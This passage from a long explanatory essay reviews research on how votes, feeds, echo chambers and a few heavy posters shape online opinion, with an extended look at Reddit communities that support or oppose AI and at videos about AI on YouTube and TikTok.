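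Someone who arrives at the thread without a hint and sees a thousand up-votes should be only 75% confident in the claim (0.595/0.79), the same as after the first two votes. This also makes a cascade fragile. If somebody posts the result of one independent test that contradicts the claim, even one no more reliable than a single reader's sums, the probability that the claim is true falls from 57% to 36% for a reader whose own hint is also unfavourable. Such readers start voting down, and votes become informative again. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this fragility to explain why fashions can change suddenly.

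### Where forums differ from the model

Real readers usually see a total rather than a list of votes in order, but this makes no difference in the model. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that only the gap between the two sides matters to a voter, and a Reddit score is that gap.

Other differences between the model and a forum matter more. Readers of an AI forum have often seen the same article or screenshot, so their hints may all be wrong together, and then even 101 separate votes would not help much. Readers also don't have to vote, and may vote a comment up because it is funny or because it annoys the other side. Glenski and Weninger found that most comments on Reddit never received a vote. But forum members can also write comments. In the model, readers who can see all the earlier hints eventually reach the right answer,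 so a comment that lists the sums someone tried helps more than another up-vote.

Some readers are also better informed than others. After two up-votes, anyone whose evidence is right more than about 75% of the time should go by that evidence and ignore the votes. But Reddit votes are anonymous, so if a researcher who has tested the chatbot properly votes the claim down, her vote looks like anyone else's. Knowing who the best-informed person is can also do harm if she votes first. If her evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, every later reader should copy her, and the thread will be right only 71% of the time. A group like this may do better if its expert votes last.

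People also trust their own hints more than the model assumes. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) tested the model with students who had to guess which of two urns the experimenters were drawing balls from, and cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible. But when Georg Weizsäcker (2010) pooled the data from 13 such experiments, he found that people typically went against their own hint only when the odds were at least two to one that it was wrong. For the third reader in the chatbot example, the odds that their hint is wrong are only about 1.3 to one. Actual cascades should therefore start later than in the model and draw on more people's knowledge.

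If some people keep using their own judgement, an undeserved early lead may not last. In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), Arnout van de Rijt re-examined experiments in which early choices had heavily favoured the worse option, and found that the better option became more popular in each. *Culling the herd* (2016) describes a similar result from a video-on-demand service. When the researchers moved films up or down a list ordered by customers' likes, later customers soon voted them back to roughly where they had been, probably because many already knew something about the films.

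Many people can judge whether a chatbot writes a decent email, and they will probably correct a silly score. Far fewer can judge whether a new training method makes a model safer, so readers of such a claim probably rely more on the votes it already has. Correction also takes time, and most people may have stopped reading a thread after a day or two.

A site can also make early votes more independent. In 2013, Reddit started letting moderators temporarily hide the scores of new comments to reduce what it called bandwagon voting. In the chatbot example, if the site hid the score until eleven readers had voted on their own hints, the majority would be wrong about 8% of the time when the score appeared, instead of 25%. Hiding the score helps less if the site still uses it to sort the comments. Sorting them at random would be fairer, but readers would have to read many dull ones.

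### Likes, shares and outrage

Votes also affect the people who receive them. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied this on Twitter, now called X, where people reward posts with likes and shares, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). They counted a tweet as outrage if its writer expressed anger, disgust or contempt at something they thought morally wrong, and blamed someone or wanted them punished. They trained software to recognise such tweets and used it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people.

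If a person's outraged tweets earned twice as many likes and shares as usual one day, they expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The effect is small and the evidence is correlational, although Brady and colleagues controlled for how much people tweeted and how many likes their other tweets received. The effect may add up over months, or be larger for politicians and others with many followers, whose outrage can earn well over double their usual response.

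They also ran two experiments with 120 people each, who scrolled through an imitation Twitter feed and then repeatedly chose which of two political tweets to post. In the first, outrage earned more likes on average, and participants chose it more often over time. Those who had started with a feed full of angry tweets were already mostly choosing outrage before they received any likes. The researchers had given participants an incentive to collect likes, so the experiment shows that people can quickly learn what a group rewards, but not how much they care about pleasing it without that incentive.

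One member of an AI forum might write that a chatbot got four out of ten sums wrong, while another, reacting to the same mistakes, might write that its makers are crooks who knowingly sold a broken product. If the second comment gets more up-votes, both members have a reason to write that way next time, and newcomers may pick up the style by reading. The comments would then sound angrier even if nobody had learned anything new about the chatbot.

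A forum's members may also feel less angry than they sound. Brady and colleagues measured what people wrote, not what they felt. In a later paper, *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote particular tweets, and found that readers overestimated their outrage. Readers who overestimated individuals' outrage also thought the whole group was more hostile and extreme than it was. A visitor who judges AI critics or enthusiasts by their most popular threads could easily make the same mistake.

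### Votes and beliefs

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a blog post about the experiment with Muchnik and Aral, explains how they checked whether false up-votes changed users' opinions or just attracted more people who like to vote up. They followed the same users over time and found little evidence that the false votes drew in a different kind of voter. Instead, similar people gave a larger share of up-votes, which the three researchers regard as a change of opinion.

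It was a change of opinion about a comment, however, and a person can like a comment without believing what it says. Neither Muchnik's team nor Glenski and Weninger asked voters whether they believed the claims they had voted on. The vote counts would look the same whether someone voted up a joke about chatbots and soon forgot it, or read fifty such jokes and gradually came to think that chatbots are useless.

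None of these experiments was about AI, and the subject of a thread seems to matter. MIT News reported that false up-votes led to further up-votes on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news. Perhaps people hold firmer views on IT, or some topics had too few comments for an effect to show. A thread about AI and jobs could count as politics, business, economics or IT, so it is hard to tell from these results how strongly early votes would affect it.

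## Experiments that changed people's social media feeds

The voting experiments did not measure beliefs. To find out whether like-minded feeds make opinions more extreme, researchers have to change what a random selection of people see and then survey everyone in the study. The best-known experiments that do this are about American party politics, so they are only indirect evidence about opinions on AI.

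### Facebook in 2020

During the 2020 presidential election, university researchers worked with Meta to measure how much of what Facebook users saw came from like-minded sources. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that the median American user got 50.4% of the posts they saw from friends, pages and groups on their own political side, and 14.7% from the other side. About one user in five got more than three-quarters from their own side. Political content made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

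The researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 adults who agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December, Facebook moved all posts from like-minded sources, political or not, lower in the feeds of about half of them. Like-minded posts made up 36.2% of what this group saw, about a third less than the control group's 53.7%. Posts from sources on the other political side made up less than half of the difference, and the rest came from sources with no clear leaning.

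Surveys after the election measured eight attitudes, including how extreme people's ideology was, how closely their views on issues and candidates followed one side's line, what they believed about election misconduct, and affective polarisation (liking one's own party's supporters and disliking the other's). None changed measurably. Seven of the differences were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, roughly the distance between the 50th and 51st person in a line of a hundred. Nyhan and colleagues also found no effects in subgroups, such as people whose feeds had been especially like-minded.

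Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which had an interest in the result. But the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, they published their plan before they had the data, and Meta could not block publication.

The experiment is strong evidence that cutting like-minded posts by about a third does not quickly moderate people's politics, but weaker evidence about how people formed their political views. The average participant in the treated group saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143. If about 7% of the missing 51 were political, the feed lost only three or four political posts a day. Most participants had also used Facebook for years, and three months may be too short to undo the effects of that. Nyhan and colleagues add that increasing like-minded posts might have a larger effect than reducing them, but they chose not to test an increase for ethical reasons.

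### Paying people to hear the other side

Another approach is to add posts from political opponents to an otherwise unchanged feed. For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans in October 2017, all of whom used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a randomly selected group of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and campaigners on the other side. To check that people were reading, the researchers paid them up to $18 more to answer weekly questions about the tweets and to name an animal whose picture the account had posted and later deleted.

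Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale than those who did not. Democrats became very slightly more liberal, by an amount that could easily be chance. Bail and colleagues also estimated a much larger effect, 0.60 points, for the 53 Republicans who answered every question correctly. This is not separate evidence, because the calculation roughly takes the average effect on everyone who got the offer and attributes all of it to those 53. It assumes the tweets had no effect on people who read them less carefully.

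It is unclear why Republicans moved away from the view they were hearing. The accounts reposted prominent people, who tend to be more partisan than ordinary voters, and some participants may have found them annoying. Others may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts this result with a two-month Facebook experiment in which people saw news from outlets on the other side and came to dislike the other party less. A news article may provoke people less than a politician's tweet does.

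Conversation may affect people differently from reading posts. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment in which Sara Hobolt and colleagues had people in the United Kingdom discuss immigration policy on Zoom with little guidance. In like-minded groups, opinions became more extreme and people became more hostile to the other side. In mixed groups, hostility fell. The like-minded result fits the Colorado experiment, which had no mixed groups. Reading and conversation therefore need separate tests, and a forum member may do mostly one or the other.

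### Reordering the feed on X

By 2024, researchers could reorder a platform's feed without its permission, using a browser extension to intercept posts before they appeared and a language model to sort them within seconds. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method on X, in a study that *Science* published in 2025. The model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

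The study lasted ten days and had 1,256 participants, whose feeds were unchanged for the first three days. In one experiment, the extension then moved hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them than a control group did. In the other, it added hostile posts from the participant's own side. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder than theirs.

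Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero or more than four degrees. Piccardi and colleagues note that two degrees is about as much as Americans' feelings have changed in three years. A change of two degrees out of a hundred is therefore interesting across a whole country, though it would be too small to notice in a friend. The researchers took the final measurement the day after the experiment ended, so it does not show whether the change lasted.

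In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before, so some people switched to it, others switched away from it, and the rest stayed on the feed they already had.

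Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on current affairs to the right. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 25% of those assigned to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. In the same two groups, 41% and 33% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these views, although that comparison included three times as many people. Neither switch affected people's party loyalty or their dislike of the other party.

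The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more political activists, and fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched it on also began following more conservative activists, whose posts would have stayed in their feeds even if they had switched it off again. Gauthier and colleagues think this is why switching it off had so little effect. However, people who had chosen a chronological feed may react differently to the same posts than people who had kept the default.

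*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments. A browser extension used five algorithms to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit over about six months around the 2024 election. One algorithm promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and another added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum. Taken together, the five reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. They had no clear effect on empathy for the other side, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people who also used their phones still saw the ordinary feed there.

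### Why Facebook's result was different

Part of the disagreement is about whether a tiny change counts as an effect. Stray and colleagues report a fall of 0.027, which is no larger than the differences that Nyhan and colleagues treat as close to zero. The Facebook experiment was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about that size and did not find one, but the two results are still close.

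Nyhan and colleagues sorted posts by who had written them, whereas Piccardi and colleagues sorted them by what they said. Moving like-minded sources down on Facebook only reduced uncivil posts from 3.15% of views to 2.81%. Piccardi's participants had also been seeing far more politics than Nyhan's. It made up 32% of the posts they viewed, partly because the researchers had excluded people who saw hardly any. A feed can be full of like-minded posts without being hostile, and hostility may do more than like-minded posts to make people dislike their opponents.

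Gauthier and colleagues offer the other main explanation, that removing an influence does not reverse the effect of adding it. This fits their results and may well apply to Facebook, but it cannot explain why people who already used X became warmer towards the other party when Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile posts from their feeds.

The results also depend on which attitudes the researchers measured. Someone who has voted Republican for thirty years is unlikely to change sides in seven weeks, but may have no settled opinion of Zelensky, and a few hundred posts could give them one. If Gauthier and colleagues had measured only party loyalty and affective polarisation, they too would have reported that the algorithm made no difference.

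### Who joins, who stays and who changes

In all these experiments, the researchers randomly assigned what participants saw. In ordinary life, people choose their own communities, so a community's opinions can become more extreme through selection (who joins and who stays) as well as through influence.

Suppose a forum has 100 members, and a survey scores their opposition to AI from 0 to 10. Half score 4 and half score 8, so the average is 6. Over the next year, 40 of the members who scored 4 get bored and leave, as do 10 of those who scored 8. The remaining 50 average 7.2, so the forum has become more opposed to AI although nobody has changed their mind.

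A researcher who compared the forum's posts from the two years would see the same rise if every member had been persuaded to move up by 1.2 points. Following individuals over time can separate the two cases, because in the first case each person's score stays the same. But a change in members' scores doesn't prove that they influenced one another. If an AI company lays off thousands of people, members might all become more hostile to AI after reading the same news, even without the forum.

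Selection and influence can also reinforce each other. If milder members leave, the rest hear fewer arguments against their view, the condition under which the Colorado groups polarised. On X, the algorithm influenced which accounts people chose to follow, and posts from those accounts then made up more of what they read.

In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues followed individual users of r/Brexit, a subreddit about Britain's departure from the European Union. They collected 871,955 posts and comments from November 2015 to February 2021 and divided them into 27 periods separated by major political events. Paid workers labelled 5,024 of them as for Brexit, against it or neither, and the researchers used the labels to train software that classified the rest. They then gave each user a score for each period, from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for).

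Most people did not stay long enough for the forum to change them much, since 70.5% posted in only one of the 27 periods and fewer than 1% posted in three or more in a row. People who came back had written an average of 18.5 comments in a period, compared with 3.8 for people who left. Once the researchers accounted for how active people were, the strength of their opinions made almost no difference to whether they returned.

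Those who returned took a side more often than active users in general (54% versus 42%), but their position was slightly milder on average. This is partly because someone who writes one angry comment and leaves gets the most extreme score possible, while a regular who also asks neutral questions, such as about customs forms, gets a milder one. Tracking only the regulars would therefore misrepresent the opinions of everyone who had taken part.

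The regulars' views changed little, and the best predictor of a person's score in the next period was their current score. Rizoiu and colleagues conclude that selection explains the forum's opinions better than influence does. Their evidence of rapid turnover is convincing because they could count it directly. Their evidence about opinions is weaker because their software often misread comments. It scored 0.555 on a measure where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.26. They also could not see people who read the forum without posting, or know what the regulars would have believed if they had never joined.

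They also describe echo chambers as "dominant" on r/Brexit because nearly 40% of interactions were between like-minded people. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. Among the labelled texts that took a side, about 80% were against Brexit. If these texts were paired at random, about 68% of the pairs would agree (0.8² + 0.2²). The 40% figure also covers neutral people, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but when most people in a forum share a view, many interactions will be between like-minded people even if nobody seeks them out.

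### Why studies of echo chambers disagree

Another study of Reddit reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *No echo in the chambers of political interactions on Reddit* examined supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton around the 2016 election and found that they replied to the other side more than to their own. Both studies may be right, since they cover different people and measure different things.

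In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 129 studies published through 2023. Of these, 76 supported the idea of echo chambers on social media, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. The results depended heavily on the method. Researchers who mapped networks of users, for example by recording who shared whose posts, usually found echo chambers, while those who asked people about everything they read and watched usually did not.

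Imagine a member of an anti-AI subreddit who replies only to other members. A study of who talks to whom would place her in an echo chamber. But she also reads a newspaper that covers new medical uses of AI, and her sister uses a chatbot at work and likes it, so a survey of what she sees would find plenty of variety. Neither study would show whether the subreddit had changed her beliefs. To find that out, researchers would need to measure her beliefs repeatedly and preferably run an experiment.

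Each method also has a predictable bias. Network studies mostly capture people who post a lot, and these people tend to be the most partisan. In surveys, people may exaggerate how varied their reading is because variety sounds admirable. Hartmann and colleagues also found almost no research that measured the distrust of outsiders that members learn in echo chambers in Nguyen's sense. A count of 76 studies against 26 is therefore weak evidence of how many people are in an echo chamber or how it affects them.

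### From party politics to AI

None of the feed experiments described above measured opinions about AI, so they do not show how easily a feed could change those opinions. Views on AI may be easier to change than party loyalty, because most people formed them recently and have not spent years voting on them. They may be more like views on Zelensky, which shifted when people turned on X's algorithm. The reversal in Democrats' and Republicans' confidence in AI within two years also suggests that some of these views are not firm.

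Americans' general level of concern about AI has hardly changed since 2023, despite heavy news coverage. AI is also probably a small part of most people's feeds, just as politics was a small part of Facebook feeds. A feed might therefore do more to change opinions on narrow questions, such as whether the newest chatbots still make things up, than to make a worried person enthusiastic about AI. If AI becomes a firmly partisan issue, even those opinions may become harder to change.

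A good test would recruit people who rarely see posts about AI and randomly assign them to follow critics, enthusiasts or neither for several months. Removing AI posts from the feeds of committed forum members would be easier, but the results from X suggest that this could miss any effect the posts had early on. Researchers should also compare hostile posts with calm ones that make the same argument, and ask separately what people believe about AI and how they feel about those who disagree.

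Researchers studying how feeds affect opinion about AI should also check whether opinion shifts in a single direction. X's algorithm moved opinion to the right without making people more hostile to the other party, so measuring polarisation alone would have missed the shift. A feed that favoured posts praising or condemning AI could likewise change its users' views without putting anyone in an echo chamber. Meta and some other companies that run large feeds also develop AI, which is a good reason for outside researchers to run the test.

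## Reddit communities for and against AI

Until someone runs that experiment, most evidence about how groups discuss AI comes from reading what they post. Reddit suits this kind of research because its users have set up communities to oppose AI, defend it or argue about it.

The largest community against AI is r/antiai. Its members post AI pictures they dislike, complain about companies that use them and share their arguments with AI supporters. They call AI-made material "slop" and the people who promote it "AI bros". The first post appeared in March 2025, and members had written 47,035 posts by mid-June 2026.

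On r/DefendingAIArt, many members make pictures with image generators and are tired of being called thieves or talentless. They show their work, mock their critics and swap stories of abuse. Under the rules, anyone who wants a debate must go elsewhere, usually to r/aiwars, so the community is like-minded by design, much as the Colorado groups were.

r/aiwars lets in both sides. A visitor might find a long argument about copyright next to a cartoon that makes one side look stupid. It has opponents in the same room, as a Deliberative Poll does, but no briefing and nobody whose job is to draw out the quiet members.

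### Who insults whom

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured hostility in Reddit communities for and against AI. They collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits, written between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. To classify a community, they read its name, its description and 20 randomly chosen posts. A community counted as part of the conflict over AI if its stated purpose was to support, oppose or debate AI. If the name and description were unclear, at least 11 of the 20 posts had to be about that conflict. They found 15 communities against AI, four in favour and two mixed. For comparison, they included four of the busiest general AI communities: r/ChatGPT, r/OpenAI, r/singularity and r/ArtificialInteligence (sic).

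The researchers counted a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to be likely to make someone leave the discussion. Calling AI enthusiasts "disgusting ableists" met this definition, but strong criticism, such as complaining that ChatGPT fails at sums a schoolchild could do, did not. Three of the researchers labelled 766 posts by hand. They then tested ten automatic detectors against these labels and used the best one, the language model GPT-5.4-mini, to label the rest.

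| Communities | Subreddits | Posts analysed | Toxic | Whom or what the toxic posts attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For AI | 4 | 14,433 | 35.6% | Opponents of AI (67.2%) |
| Against AI | 15 | 41,447 | 29.1% | Supporters of AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 2 | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally (39.0% and 41.2%) |
| General | 4 | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

Across all the communities devoted to the conflict, 30.0% of posts were toxic, nearly seven times the rate in the general ones. The model's mistakes cannot explain a gap of that size, because when the researchers labelled a sample by hand, they judged about 27% of posts from the conflict communities toxic and about 2% of those from the general ones. In that sample, the model missed 24 of the 112 toxic posts, often because the insult was sarcastic or mild, and wrongly flagged 32 of the other 654.

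The gap is harder to interpret because people go to r/ChatGPT for help with prompts and to r/antiai because they oppose AI. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the two groups on topic, size or moderation. A comparison with forums about abortion or a football rivalry would help show whether AI makes people unusually rude or whether any forum built around a dispute is similarly rude.

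The figures also leave out much of what members see. The researchers did not label comments, and they dropped posts with fewer than five words of text below the title. In the conflict communities, nearly half of all posts had no text below the title, and many of these were probably pictures, videos or links. A community that argues mostly in memes could be much ruder or milder than its written posts.

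The table is weak evidence that AI's supporters are ruder than its opponents, because 94.3% of the posts on the pro-AI side came from one subreddit, r/DefendingAIArt. There, 37.2% of posts were toxic, compared with only 9.8% in the other three pro-AI communities combined. If each subreddit counts equally, the anti-AI side is slightly ruder (27.5% against 25.3%), but the difference could easily be chance.

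The two sides differ more clearly in their targets. Multiplying the figures in the table shows that about 24% of all posts on the pro-AI side were toxic attacks on opponents, while about 14% of those on the anti-AI side were toxic attacks on supporters. One likely reason is that people who hate AI can also insult the machines and the companies, while people who like it have little to be angry about except its critics. On r/clankers, which takes its name from an insult for robots, 84.1% of toxic posts attacked AI systems. But in the three largest anti-AI communities, including r/antiai, the main target was still supporters of AI.

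These targets matter more to the question of groupthink than the rudeness does, since a rude post can still be accurate. Nguyen's echo chambers depend on members learning to distrust outsiders, and insults are one way to teach that distrust. One pro-AI post, in the researchers' paraphrase, calls critics "clueless fools" who don't know how much manual control goes into an AI image. A member who accepts this has a reason to ignore what critics say about AI images. The "disgusting ableists" post encourages the same distrust by attacking the other side's motives. Very few studies have measured this distrust, and counting insults measures it only indirectly, since people also insult opponents whose arguments worry them.

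### A steady level of hostility

The number of posts long enough to analyse in the conflict communities rose from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. Toxicity in these communities rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024, then levelled off, staying between 26.7% and 35.2% every month after that. Toxicity in the general communities never reached 8%.

In March 2025, OpenAI released an image generator that people used to redraw their photographs in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, which infuriated many artists. Posts in the conflict communities rose by 141%, and r/antiai began that month. Yet the share of toxic posts stayed between 28.4% and 32.1% from February to April.

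Posts have not become steadily more hostile since 2024, as they might have if members kept pushing one another towards extremes. This is only weak evidence against group polarisation, because toxicity measures rudeness rather than beliefs. A member could go from wanting labels on AI art to wanting a ban on image generators without becoming ruder. The steady rate also does not show whether newcomers arrived angry or picked up the tone from the community, which is the usual difficulty of separating selection from influence.

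### What users say they go by

Many people on Reddit use AI themselves, and an opinion they form by using it is not secondhand. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 230,576 posts about generative AI written between November 2022 and June 2025. The posts came from 39 subreddits for people who use, build or follow AI, such as r/ChatGPT, r/MachineLearning and r/midjourney. None of Zhang and colleagues' 15 anti-AI communities was among the 39.

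Paid volunteers labelled 2,690 posts. Five people read each post and decided whether the writer trusted AI, distrusted it, did both or did neither. The researchers kept the 2,227 posts on which at least three of the five agreed and used them to choose a language model, GPT-5.1, to label the full set. It classified 31% of posts as expressing trust, 26% distrust, 41% neither and 1% both.

Pessianzadeh and colleagues conclude that trust modestly outweighs distrust, but in the posts that people had labelled, distrust was ahead by 44% to 36%, and only 17% expressed neither. The difference may come from how the researchers drew the sample or from the posts they discarded, but either way trust's five-point lead is not secure. Mixed feelings are probably also more common than 1%, because in a test the model recognised only 15% of the posts that expressed both trust and distrust, compared with 91%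 of the distrustful posts and 80% of the trusting ones.

The researchers then had a model pick the reason behind each opinion from a list of six, which included personal experience, reports from the media or experts, discussions on social media, and the experiences of friends or colleagues. Personal experience accounted for most of the trust and most of the distrust, while discussions on social media accounted for very little of either. At first glance, this is strong evidence against the idea that people get their opinions of AI from one another.

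This finding carries less weight because of who was posting. Nearly everyone who writes on r/ChatGPT has used ChatGPT. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, and they would give different reasons for their opinions. Pessianzadeh and colleagues note that Reddit's users are younger and keener on technology than the general population. The study therefore describes the people most likely to have firsthand experience with AI.

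They were also mostly discussing matters that experience can settle. Writers who trusted AI praised its competence and reliability, and those who distrusted it complained of mistakes and failures. Ethical concerns were much rarer. Aria Pessianzadeh, quoted in Drexel University's press release about the research, *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, summed up what people were asking as "Does it work? Is it accurate? Can I rely on it?" A programmer can answer those questions for her own work in a week. But she can't learn from using AI how many jobs it will destroy or whether people could control a much more capable system, so she has to rely on others on those subjects.

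A complaint based on experience can become secondhand as a thread goes on. In one of the posts the volunteers read, a user says that GPT-4 is suddenly working very badly and asks whether anyone else has noticed. The user has seen the bad answers firsthand. But suppose fifty people reply that they have noticed it too, and the user concludes that OpenAI has quietly made the product worse. That belief would rest mostly on the replies, which are a skewed sample because people whose chatbot was working normally had little reason to open the thread. A model given only the first post would still classify the opinion as personal experience.

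People are also bad at noticing when others have influenced them. Jessica Nolan and colleagues showed this in *Normative Social Influence Is Underdetected* (2008), a study of why Californians saved energy at home. People rated their neighbours' behaviour as the least important of four reasons, behind protecting the environment, benefiting society and saving money. Yet their estimates of how much their neighbours saved were the best predictor of how much they said they saved themselves. Forum members may likewise not notice that the forum has shaped their views, so the lack of posts crediting it is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

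The study is good evidence that people who use AI judge its usefulness largely by what it does for them, which is a reason not to dismiss all opinion about AI as hearsay. It provides much less evidence about people who don't use AI, or about claims that people can't test by using it.

Experience with AI doesn't make people agree about it either. The University of Rochester's *Who is more polarized about AI* describes a 2024 study of 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits in roughly the first six months after ChatGPT's release. Comments in technology subreddits were more often strongly positive or strongly negative than comments elsewhere. Commenters in other subreddits tended to present AI as a force for good but worry about jobs. Jiebo Luo, who led the research, attributed the division in technology subreddits to the commenters' personal knowledge. They may have known more, but people with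 strong feelings about AI are also more likely to join a technology forum.

The non-technology subreddits in the study included r/futurology, whose members discuss future technology, and r/wallstreetbets, where people boast about risky share trades. Neither is a cross-section of the "general public", which the university contrasts with the "tech community" when presenting the result. The researchers counted r/singularity as a technology subreddit, while Zhang and colleagues included it among the general communities where few posts were toxic, so people in a forum can apparently hold strong and opposite views of AI without being especially rude about them.

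### A few people write most of the posts

All three Reddit studies counted posts or comments, so people who post often counted for more than people who rarely do. According to TechSpot, the psychologists Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel compare social media to a funhouse mirror that amplifies extreme voices and mutes moderate ones. According to the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026), 10% of users produce over 90% of political content online. Posting in forums about AI may be more or less concentrated.

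In a hypothetical AI forum with 1,000 members, the 100 most active write nine posts each in a month and the other 900 write 100 posts between them, so a tenth of the members produce 90% of the posts. If 33 of the active members are always hostile and everyone else is always polite, 297 of the 1,000 posts are hostile. That is about the same share as Zhang and colleagues found in the conflict communities, but it comes from only 3.3% of the members. A visitor would see the same share in a forum where all 1,000 members wrote one post each and 297 of them wrote a hostile one.

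The first case seems roughly true of the worst abuse on Reddit as a whole. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) used data on every account active over 18 months. Only 3.1% had posted anything severely toxic, but those accounts wrote 33.3% of all the content on the site, counting their polite comments as well as their toxic ones. Across three studies, 1,090 Americans guessed on average that about four in ten accounts had posted something severely toxic.

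In one of the studies, participants were good at picking out which comments a computer program had rated severely toxic, so they had not simply misunderstood the term. They were also nearly right about how much of all content the toxic accounts wrote, guessing 38% in the first study. They seem to have noticed how much such people post and assumed that there were many of them.

How wrong they were depends on the threshold for toxicity. The 3.1% covers accounts that, in a year and a half, posted at least one comment that nine in ten readers would find severely toxic, by the program's estimate. If the threshold is half of readers, the figure is 33.1%, only about eight points below the average guess. Zhang and colleagues used a milder definition of toxicity, so the 3.1% is a poor guide to how many members of r/antiai or r/DefendingAIArt have insulted somebody.

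Researchers can make the visitor's mistake too. *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) describes a paper in which Lisa Oswald and colleagues compare outspoken users to the tip of an iceberg, which reveals little about the shape of the rest. They warn that scholars who treat posts as a sample of opinion can mislead politicians and people who never use social media. They suggest, among other things, showing how many people viewed a post as well as how many shared it, so that the silent majority is partly visible.

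The few members who post the most still matter to everyone else in a forum, because they write most of what the others read. Even if 95% of r/antiai's members never insult anyone, they spend their time there reading posts by those who do.

### Dancing pandas and stolen art

In June 2026, Stanford political scientist Andy Hall published *Memes > Doom*, a Free Systems analysis of what people see about AI on YouTube and TikTok. He and his colleagues searched for words linked to positive or negative views of AI and collected about 25,000 videos from 2026, with more than two billion views in all. They used language models to sort the videos into "adopters" and "resisters" based on their transcripts. Adopters led resisters by roughly three to one. The shares below are weighted by views, and smaller categories make up the rest.

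| Adopters | Share | Resisters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI memes and effects | 43% | Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education and learning | 8% | General hatred of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Threats to human survival | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

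Random-sample polls from the same year found many more Americans negative about AI than positive. Hall's ratio is three to one the other way, and much of that lead comes from what he counts as adoption. The largest category consists of things like AI-generated dancing pandas, whose makers use AI without necessarily having any opinion of it. Leaving that category out would cut the lead to about 1.7 to one, assuming the ratio is weighted by views in the same way as the shares. Hall says the result does not mean people feel positive about AI, and he chose the word "adopters" for that reason.

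Readers of the report also pointed out in the comments that Hall had classified the content of the videos but not how viewers reacted. A video with two million views and a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop" counts the same as one that everybody loved, and the platform's algorithm may have shown it to people who never asked for it. Still, Hall makes a fair point that someone who followed only politicians and national news could miss how many people are quietly using AI.

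The list of complaints is probably more useful than the ratio. Theft of creative work comes first, which fits the prominence of art in the Reddit communities. Data centres come last, although politicians talk about them often in speeches. Threats to human survival account for 8%. Hall found that many of the most popular videos on that subject show a well-known figure such as Geoffrey Hinton giving a warning, or summarise what such people think. Viewers of these videos get a secondhand opinion but can tell whose it is, whereas someone who watches a stranger explain that AI is demonic cannot trace the claim to anybody with relevant knowledge.

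Some of what people see about AI is paid for. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that Silicon Valley backers, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were putting more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a network of political groups that opposes strict regulation of AI. The network planned to spend the money on campaign donations and online advertising. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that wants stronger safeguards. Such spending is a reason to be careful with counts of videos and views, since an advertiser can buy a large audience for a message few people would have chosen to share. Both are open political campaigns, though, and neither is evidence that anyone has been paying for posts on r/antiai or r/DefendingAIArt.

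## The claim that a ChatGPT email uses a bottle of water

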